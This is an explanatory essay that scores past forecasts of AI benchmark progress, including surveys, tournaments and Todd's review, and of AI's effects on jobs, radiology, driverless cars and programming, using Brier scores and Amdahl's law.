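While Grace's team was running its second survey, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts about threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters, who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, and the others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They made their forecasts between June and October 2022, before ChatGPT, and earned rewards for accuracy and for persuading one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

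The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
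| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these had been four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' Brier score would be about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58. Both groups would have done far better by answering 50% each time. But the four results aren't independent, since a better language model tends to raise all of these scores together, so it makes more sense to count them as one very big surprise than as four separate failures.

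*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and that both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical individual in the tournament was less accurate than two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. The median probably beat the "no change" rule but did not beat trend extrapolation.

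The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. "No change" is a good forecast for the number of countries with nuclear weapons, but it would have been a very poor one for the AI benchmarks.

The participants expected too much of green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. They also expected machines to be removing 0.32 or 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both outcomes depended on companies building many expensive plants, whereas researchers can test a new language model on math the day it is finished.

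People's accuracy on the 38 short-horizon questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about risks by 2100. We therefore can't yet use short-horizon accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. AI Impacts repeated its survey in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, they expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems publishable in a top journal, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which a foundation offers $1 million each.

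The forecast was 27 years, but it took just under three. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The forecast was off by about 24 years, which is too large an error to be explained by disagreement over how much human help a proof can have and still count as AI's work.

The researchers' forecasts had even been moving in the wrong direction. In the next survey, in December 2024, they expected AI to solve this kind of problem in about 2054 instead of 2050, less than two years before it did. Alexander describes a joke among forecasters, called Platt's Law, that transformative AI is always about 30 years away, as the 2024 forecast was for this kind of problem.

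Forecasts for AI in general did move closer. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the dates by which researchers in successive surveys saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people:

| Survey | 50% date |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2042 |

Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but there is reason to be skeptical of them, because the answers change so much with the wording of the question that respondents probably don't have firm opinions. When respondents to the 2024 survey were asked when AI could take over every occupation, which is nearly the same question, their answer was 2098. The 2016 survey had a similar gap, between 2061 and 2138. Levermore gives a smaller example from 2016. Researchers said AI would have an even chance of writing a top-40 hit in ten years, but when asked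 for the chance that it could do so within ten years, they said 27.5%.

The sample may also have biased the forecasts toward slower progress. Only 10% of the 19,874 people invited to the 2024 survey replied. The survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who are the most likely to know what the next models can do, because they now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to build its invitation list.

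### One-year forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did much better when predicting only a year ahead. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. The respondents were rather unusual in that most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared the median answers with the results.

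| Measure, end of 2025 | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard math problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
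| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect, partly by accident, because errors in opposite directions roughly canceled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored about 24% on the test, up from 2%. Forecasts made before the announcement were typically about 30% below the final result, and those made after it were about 10% above.

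People also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in three areas: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, a little worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge skill reliably.

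The forecasters did worst on revenue and public concern, which are effects of AI rather than capabilities. The three companies' annualized revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, was nearly twice the forecast. Some of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 number for OpenAI. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But someone who started from that figure and assumed revenue would triple would still have guessed too low, at $19.2 billion. Forecasts of public concern were too high, because some people expected job losses and fears about AI safety to make AI a leading political issue by the end of the forecast year.

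More than a third of the respondents also gave 80% ranges, which should contain the true value four times in five. When Epoch AI's figures are pooled, the ranges contained it 81% of the time for the five benchmarks and 65% of the time for revenue and public concern. There were only seven questions, and a different result on one of them would have turned more than a hundred hits into misses or the reverse, so these percentages are less reliable than the number of ranges suggests. Still, they fit the idea that people who follow AI closely can predict next year's test scores better than next year's effects.

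Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third out of the 421, reviewed these predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra's forecasts were too high for almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, and the revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low. The journalist Dylan Matthews is more generous in *The AI people have been right a lot*, calling Cotra's predictions for 2025 "very, very accurate". Both descriptions are reasonable, because a forecaster can make large errors and still finish third if most of the others make larger ones.

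In late 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for a 90% range on each of 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) concluded that readers were probably overconfident, giving ranges that were too narrow. Carlini based this on how the answers were distributed, because it was too early to grade them.

Disagreement between forecasts can show overconfidence even before the result is known. If half of the readers are 90% sure that models will score between 20% and 50% on a test, and the other half are equally sure of a score between 60% and 90%, at least half of the ranges will miss the actual score, when only one in ten should.

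### Events expected by 2030 or 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a permanent panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has answered questions about AI every month since June 2025. It has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents the first results, in which the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but only a 10% chance by 2027. The 2027 forecast isn't absurd, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, but its Brier score is 0.81.

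Only 23% of the experts expected models to score close to the maximum on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. By September 2026, the best score was 94%.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon for software tasks went out of date even faster. In a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% reliability to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours, and the public's median was 3 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, while the survey was still open.

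In the same survey, panelists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, as they had nine months earlier. The superforecasters had started lower, but their average rating rose about twice as much as the experts', and the two groups now largely agree.

These cases can't show how accurate LEAP is overall, because any forecast for 2030 that has already been settled in 2026 must have been too slow, and those that are too fast can't be settled yet. For example, the median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, about four times the share when the panel began, and 15% of adults to use AI for companionship every day. Either figure could prove too high.

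One of LEAP's most quoted results also needed a correction. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. But the question had asked what percentage of the panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that this scenario best matched what had happened. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), an online forum post, pointed out the difference, and the institute changed its wording.

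The two numbers can be very far apart. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, and so puts the chance of rapid progress close to zero, would still answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The corrected figure is a forecast of how people will vote, and it can't be converted into a probability without knowing how sure each expert was.

### Which groups were too slow

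The most recent attempt to score several groups' forecasts together is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), by the writer Benjamin Todd, who was also a LEAP panelist. Todd looked at 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a fairly small amount. Todd estimates that things they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

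Todd's own forecasts were faster than most people's, and the largest errors were still on the slow side:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a Millennium-type problem by December 2027 | Todd: 7% | Solved in September 2026 |
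| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

Forecasters differed widely on programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on the hard version of LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, while the median forecast was low. The optimistic minority came closest to the actual result, so anyone who looked only at the median would have missed the most accurate forecasts.

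A few people predicted the breakthroughs in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Many people make bold predictions about AI, so it isn't clear how much credit Schmidt deserves for one correct guess. Readers in 2025 also had no obvious way to know that his prediction was the one to believe.

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little effect on total employment or economic output by now, and Todd considers that forecast correct. So people who underestimated what the models could do were sometimes right about their effects.

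### Why most forecasts were too slow

A common mistake is to think about benchmark scores in percentage points. Suppose the best model scores 2% on a hard test one year and 4% the next. Adding two points a year gives 14% five years later. The S-shaped curve used for the TutorBench dates, with a ceiling of 100%, gives 60%. Todd made this mistake in early 2025 by treating a rise from 10% to 12% as similar to a rise from 2% to 4%. A rise from 10% to 20% would have been a closer match.

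AI progress also sped up in 2024, and a forecaster in early 2025 couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was sensible given the uncertainty. The faster trend continued, so these forecasts predicted slower progress than actually occurred.

The superforecasters' large errors may come from their habit of assuming that things will stay roughly as they are. On most political questions that is the best starting point, and people earn a good record by doubting predictions of dramatic change. But the habit leads them to guess too low when what they are forecasting doubles every few months. The tournament results fit this explanation, since superforecasters matched the experts over all 38 questions but did much worse on the four AI results.

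People are also poor at guessing which tasks will be hard for AI. In the 2022 survey, the order in which researchers expected AI to manage the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. They expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds before it managed any other task, but it still hadn't done so when Alexander was writing. Todd expected a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers and solving problems that nobody had solved, but the gap turned out to be quite small, at least in mathematics.

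Forecasters sometimes understood the technology but misjudged how companies would act. Several people in the AI Digest survey gave low forecasts for Cybench because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The final score was 20 points above the median forecast.

AI may be harder to predict than other subjects. Metaculus, a website where people compete at forecasting, combines its users' predictions, giving more weight to users with better records. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 of its yes-or-no questions, in which the combined forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequency by 1.25 points on average. On the 56 questions about AI, the advantage was only 0.88 points. But those questions might have been unusually difficult.

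A panel of experts for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence similarly concluded that, even five years earlier, few people had predicted where AI would be today, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace continues (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*).

### Forecasts that were too fast

Shifting every AI forecast earlier by a fixed amount would be a mistake, because progress has clearly been slower than forecast in some cases. The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, where the AI Digest group expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025 and the best model reached 80.9%. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI soon takes over AI research, predicted 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual score was 74.5%, only slightly above the 72% at which the forecast started.

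Part of the trouble was that scores were already high. Epoch AI found that all the models it had run on SWE-bench Verified had together solved 87% of the problems. To reach a forecast of 88%, a single model would therefore have had to solve more problems than all of those models combined. Many forecasters had noticed that scores rise quickly in the middle of an S-shaped curve, but they seem to have underestimated how soon this curve would flatten.

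People also read too much into sudden jumps in scores. After o3's result on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's reviewer thought 75% by the end of 2025 was a reasonable forecast, but the score at the end of the year was 40.7%. The TutorBench forecast for OpenAI's models was also too high because it relied on the big rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

Overall, progress was slower than *AI 2027* predicted, but by less than its critics expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped create the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months. They later raised the estimate to 75%, or 16 months, and Todd puts it between 70% and 90%. Revenue was again the exception. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September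 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Some predictions by company leaders missed by much more. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of the five forecasts it has settled, including this one, as misses. This record is much worse than the one Todd found for company leaders, probably because the site selects the most attention-grabbing public claims. Several of the forecasts were also about jobs and workplaces rather than what a model could do.

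The 2016 researchers were too optimistic about robots and games. They expected machines to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021 or 2022 and to beat the best StarCraft players by 2020. Alexander judged that neither had happened by 2023. Levermore found that AI's ability to write text and code had improved faster than the researchers expected.

Tutoring may not follow the faster group, even though it consists mostly of text. The most surprising results came in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answer, and nobody in these surveys and tournaments made a scored forecast about tutoring. The only school task they covered was the history essay. TutorBench results don't show a clear direction either, because OpenAI's models fell short of their trend while Muse Spark scored far above every other model. A forecaster therefore has good reason to expect a mathematics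 or programming result earlier than the median expert does, but much weaker reason to change a predicted date for human-level tutoring.

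## How accurate predictions of AI's effects on work and the economy have been

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but people who predict its effects on jobs and industries have usually overestimated them. In those cases, the change came later than predicted, on a smaller scale or not at all. The table scores some of the best-known predictions. Geoffrey Hinton is a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist whose research led to modern AI, Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who used to teach at MIT, Sam Altman runs OpenAI and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic.

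| Prediction | Due | At the deadline | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: AI reads scans better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | True of some conditions, on tests | True of more conditions, but hospitals still need radiologists |
| Hinton, 2016: stop training radiologists | Same | Bad advice | Shortage of radiologists |
| Executives, by 2017: 18 promises about self-driving cars | 2025 or earlier | None kept | Driverless taxis in 13 to 15 areas |
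| Brooks, 2018: no go-anywhere driverless taxis in a big US city before 2032 | 2032 | Not due | Already wrong, on most readings |
| Musk, 2025: 500 driverless taxis in Austin, and service in six more cities | End of 2025 | Miss | Service in at least one of the six |
| Altman, 2025: AI agents join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partial hit | Clear in programming, hard to see elsewhere |
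| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Miss | True at Anthropic |
| Amodei, 2025: half of entry-level office jobs disappear | 2030 | Not due | Open |

### Radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should "stop training radiologists now". The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, then adding that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that the argument seemed compelling at the time.

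Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnosis of scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was about what AI would be able to do, which is Hinton's own field. The advice depended on how hospitals work, how insurers pay and what else radiologists do, which Hinton knew much less about.

The forecast of AI's capabilities was fairly accurate. Mousa recounts in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that a model released in 2017 detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. American regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models. But most of these models can be used for only one question about one type of image, and their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital.

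Breast cancer screening had already shown that software can do well in tests without helping in clinics. In the 1990s, trials found that doctors read mammograms more accurately with the help of software. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 doctors used it on about 74% of mammograms. By then, an analysis of 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics from 1998 to 2002 had found no benefit. Doctors at the seven clinics that had adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

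One problem was that doctors trusted the software too much. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who read films with the software's prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while a separate group without prompts caught 68%. Many in the first group seem to have taken a missing prompt to mean that the film was clear, an effect that testing the software alone would not have revealed.

Hinton's advice turned out badly. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A radiology residency often takes five or six years, so a doctor who ignored Hinton and started one in 2016 would have finished around 2022 and had no trouble finding work. A physician writing in the New Republic knows at least a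 few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

The boom in radiology is easy to exaggerate, though. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a government projection that employment in the field will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, only slightly more than the 3% projected for all occupations.

Hinton now calls the prediction "way early" and gives two reasons, quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). First, hospitals did more scans because scans became cheaper and faster. Second, he had based his idea of a radiologist on one former student, who didn't much like people and had taken a job that involved only interpreting scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, according to Business Today's *AI job losses or new opportunities?* (2026).

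### Driverless cars

Brooks made a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has scored them every January since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also returns to a 2017 chart of 20 predictions that major executives made about self-driving cars. Eighteen have come due, some as long as seven years ago. By Brooks's count, none had come true by the start of 2026, even late.

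Elon Musk's promises for 2025 were no more accurate. In October, Musk said that Tesla's driverless taxi service in Austin would grow to 500 cars by the end of December. In November, the plan changed to doubling the fleet, which had started at 30 cars. Tesla's cars in Austin also carried an employee in the front passenger seat to step in if something went wrong. Musk also wanted the service to be in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of the year. It reached none of them that year, but did reach Houston in 2026. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) puts Tesla's service area there at about 250 square miles in October.

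But Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). Infobae counts 15 markets, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts 13 operating areas. In January, Brooks thought Waymo had a good chance of reaching ten cities by the end of the year.

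Brooks was too pessimistic about this kind of service. In 2018 he wrote that no big American city would have driverless taxis that let riders choose any pickup and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo was running a very similar service in San Francisco by the end of 2024. Brooks hasn't fully conceded that he was wrong, because Waymo's staff help the cars remotely when they get stuck, and he wrote that people believed this happened every few miles.

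Figures that Waymo has to report to California suggest that remote help is much rarer. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops for remote help in 33.3 million miles between July and September, or one every 206 miles. The cars may also get some help without stopping. They fall short of what the executives promised in 2017, but most passengers would call them driverless.

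Most of Brooks's other forecasts have held up, but he wrote most of them in the form "no earlier than", which is easier to get right because the forecast is correct if the event happens late or never happens. In 2018, for example, he predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027, and some readers called him a pessimist. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so the forecast will be correct even though Brooks himself says he was far too optimistic.

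Regulators have slowed Waymo down even where the technology mostly works. On November 11, 2026, California barred its cars from freeways after several of them drove into construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then suspended freeway driving in the rest of the country. When a human drives into a construction zone, the police deal only with that driver, but every Waymo runs the same software, so a fault in one car is a reason to restrict all of them.

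### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organization, that AI would be writing "90% of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months.

Amodei's prediction failed at its first deadline if it referred to all the code in the world. In September 2025, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot to grade the prediction, and it gave an F. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* interpreted the prediction more charitably, as a claim about Anthropic's code, but still doubted that it had come true seven months after Amodei made it.

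By January 2026, AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, according to Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding tool Claude Code (Fortune, 2026). Amodei's forecast came true at Anthropic about four months late, a small error for a prediction that sounded absurd to many programmers. The evidence for other companies is thin. AI Productivity's *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months* cites about 25% at Google in late 2024 and 30% at Microsoft in mid-2025, but both figures were out of date when the twelve months ended in March 2026.

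People who agree on these numbers still grade the prediction differently. The blogger John Gruber had saved it for a year expecting to laugh at it, but in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) he decided that Amodei's main mistake was oversimplifying. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of graded forecasts, marks it "false in the relevant sense" because the number of lines is a poor measure of programming. Both judgments are fair, because a company can have AI write every line while its engineers still decide what to build, check the result and fix what breaks. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, nevertheless presented the predicted change as one that could eliminate thousands of jobs.

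### Agents and office jobs

Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using a computer as a person would. Agents did join the workforce in programming, where Cherny, for example, had stopped writing code by hand by about November 2025. Outside software, it is hard to find a company whose output had clearly changed by December. The prediction was therefore partly right, though the word "might" made it nearly impossible to prove wrong.

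Bolder predictions did worse. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a claim from early 2025 that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of development, which was plainly false. Emad Mostaque, who founded the AI company Stability AI, predicted that by 2026 an AI would probably do any job done at a screen better, faster and more cheaply than a person. That also looks wrong, because none of the six models that Epoch AI tested in November 2026 met its standard for an employee on any task. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the forecasts for 2025 it graded were too optimistic about AI, and noted that people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to be those who expect the most from AI.

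Amodei's prediction about jobs cannot be judged yet. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Amodei has since argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work. If unemployment is 6% in 2030, he and his critics could still disagree about whether he was wrong, because he said only that the losses could happen.

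An opposing forecast in the same collection is much easier to score because it has a probability, a threshold and a period. Guive Assadi gave a chance of less than 30% that American unemployment would stay above 10% for any six months in the next five years. That isn't very reassuring, since the chance could still be more than one in four.

### Two longer records

Two other records include everything their authors predicted, hits as well as misses, so they avoid the bias toward famous failures.

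The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich and colleagues, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. The success rate was therefore 48%, or 57% if each partly right prediction counts as half.

It is hard to tell whether 57% is a good score. The authors chose mostly unlikely events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing, and someone who picked safer ones would have scored higher but told readers less. They gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check their calibration. They also grade themselves, and half of the verdicts in the latest round were partial hits, the category that leaves the most room for generous grading.

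Up to the 2024 report, their forecasts about industry (companies, products and adoption) scored 75%, compared with 63% for research, 44% for hardware and 38% for investment, so their results don't show that effects are always harder to predict than research. There were only ten forecasts about industry and four about investment, but the differences are plausible. Whether companies adopt a new tool depends on many small decisions, while a single regulator or board meeting can stop one company from buying another.

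Many of the predictions that missed came true later. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, and it had by 2022. In 2023 they predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training one model within a year, which also happened, but later. They were right to mark both as misses, because a company that had prepared for either event within a year would have prepared too soon.

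Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting record comes from a single essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT and almost four years before he helped write *AI 2027*. The essay predicts AI's development year by year, and Collier reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

Kokotajlo predicted the main sequence of events accurately. He expected chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, then groups of models that check one another's work, and finally useful AI assistants in 2026. He expected excitement about AI to build through 2023, when training a model would cost more than $100 million. He also predicted American restrictions on selling chips to China, although he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022.

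He expected AI propaganda to become so effective that by 2026 American liberals and conservatives would be using separate versions of the internet. He told Collier that this prediction was basically a miss, though he isn't sure how much hidden influence there is. He also wrongly expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, partly because he overestimated how fast companies could build factories.

He underestimated some changes. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, but by his account billions do. He recalls predicting no self-driving cars, but Waymo provides half a million rides a week. He also predicted that AI would add nothing to economic growth in 2026. Axios reported in November that the American economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and that the government had revised the figure up partly because of investment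 in AI. The growth came from building data centers rather than from workers getting more done.

The essay deserves some credit for being written so early, but less than a set of forecasts with probabilities would. Kokotajlo says that parts of it were too vague to score and that he was lucky to get the exact years right. Like Geraghty and Goldstein's essay on AI tutors, it also gets attention largely because its predictions were close.

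### What had changed by late 2026

National statistics show that AI is widely used but has had rather little effect so far. A quarter of American businesses and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour worked was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, which is at the low end of the range for the past two years. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies said AI had affected their operating profit at all, and this share had stopped growing.

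The output figure doesn't rule out a useful effect. Suppose the quarter of businesses that use AI produce a quarter of the country's output, and AI has made their workers 4% more productive over two years. That would raise the national figure by 1%, or half a percentage point a year, and it moves by more than that for other reasons. The figure does rule out the kind of change that Mostaque predicted, because companies that employ millions of people to work at screens would have noticed if AI could already do all of those jobs more cheaply.

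The best evidence on how much AI's productivity gains increase final output comes from programming. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match the releases. A forecaster who looked only at coding activity would have expected an effect several times too large.

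### Why a faster task changes a job so little

A simple formula, which engineers call Amdahl's law, explains much of this. Suppose AI makes a share s of a job f times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The worker's total output is then multiplied by

1 / (1 − s + s/f)

Mousa cites a 2012 study in which radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that instantly, each radiologist could handle 56% more patients (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56). Hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if demand grew by less than that. Between 2000 and 2008, when hospitals switched from film to digital images and reading became faster, the number of scans per insured American grew by 60%. The 36% figure is probably too low for the many radiologists who now read scans from home and rarely meet a patient, and their jobs are more exposed to automation.

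The same formula fits the programming result if writing code is about 36% of the work of releasing software. With s at 0.36 and f at 2.8, output rises by 30%. This is only one possible explanation, since AI may also produce a lot of code that nobody needs. But a large gain on one task can become a modest gain overall even when nothing has gone wrong.

Teachers are an extreme case. Science teachers in England saved 25 minutes a week by preparing lessons with ChatGPT, which is less than 1% of a 50-hour week.

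Law and insurance also keep people in jobs that software could partly do, and better software alone doesn't remove these barriers. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurer for Americans with low incomes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A developer that retrains a medical model needs new approval. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that no physician has checked, because one fault in a program could harm thousands of patients before anybody noticed. One insurer's policy has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion".

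Organizations are slow to change how they work, even where the law allows more. In a 2025 survey that Mousa cites, only 19% of respondents who had begun to pilot or deploy AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. Offices, schools and clinics usually add their first computers to the old way of working, then take years to reorganize the work around them. Papert complained of this in schools.

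These delays don't apply to a person who opens a chatbot at home, because no regulator has to approve it, no colleague has to change what they do, and it is often free. That is why Kokotajlo's forecast for chatbot users was too low, and why students adopted chatbots so much faster than schools did. Spending can also grow before results appear, because companies buy AI in the hope of a benefit. Forecasts of AI companies' revenue were far too low in the same years that forecasts of AI's effects on jobs were too high.

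### Late, or modest?

The best argument that the effects are merely late is that many failed predictions later came true or nearly did. AI writes almost all of Anthropic's code, driverless taxis carry passengers in more than a dozen areas, and the predicted $1 billion training run happened. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. OpenAI's AI solved one nine months after that deadline. If AI keeps overcoming technical obstacles sooner than experts expect, its effects may arrive at most five years later than predicted.

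Amdahl's law also supports this argument. When AI takes over 36% of a job completely, output per worker rises by 56%. At 90%, output is ten times as high, and at 99% a hundred times. Effects could therefore stay small for years and then grow very quickly as AI takes on the last few tasks. Some managers think they are already near that point. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, as saying that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" right now. The article, a column from a company in the field, argues against his view.

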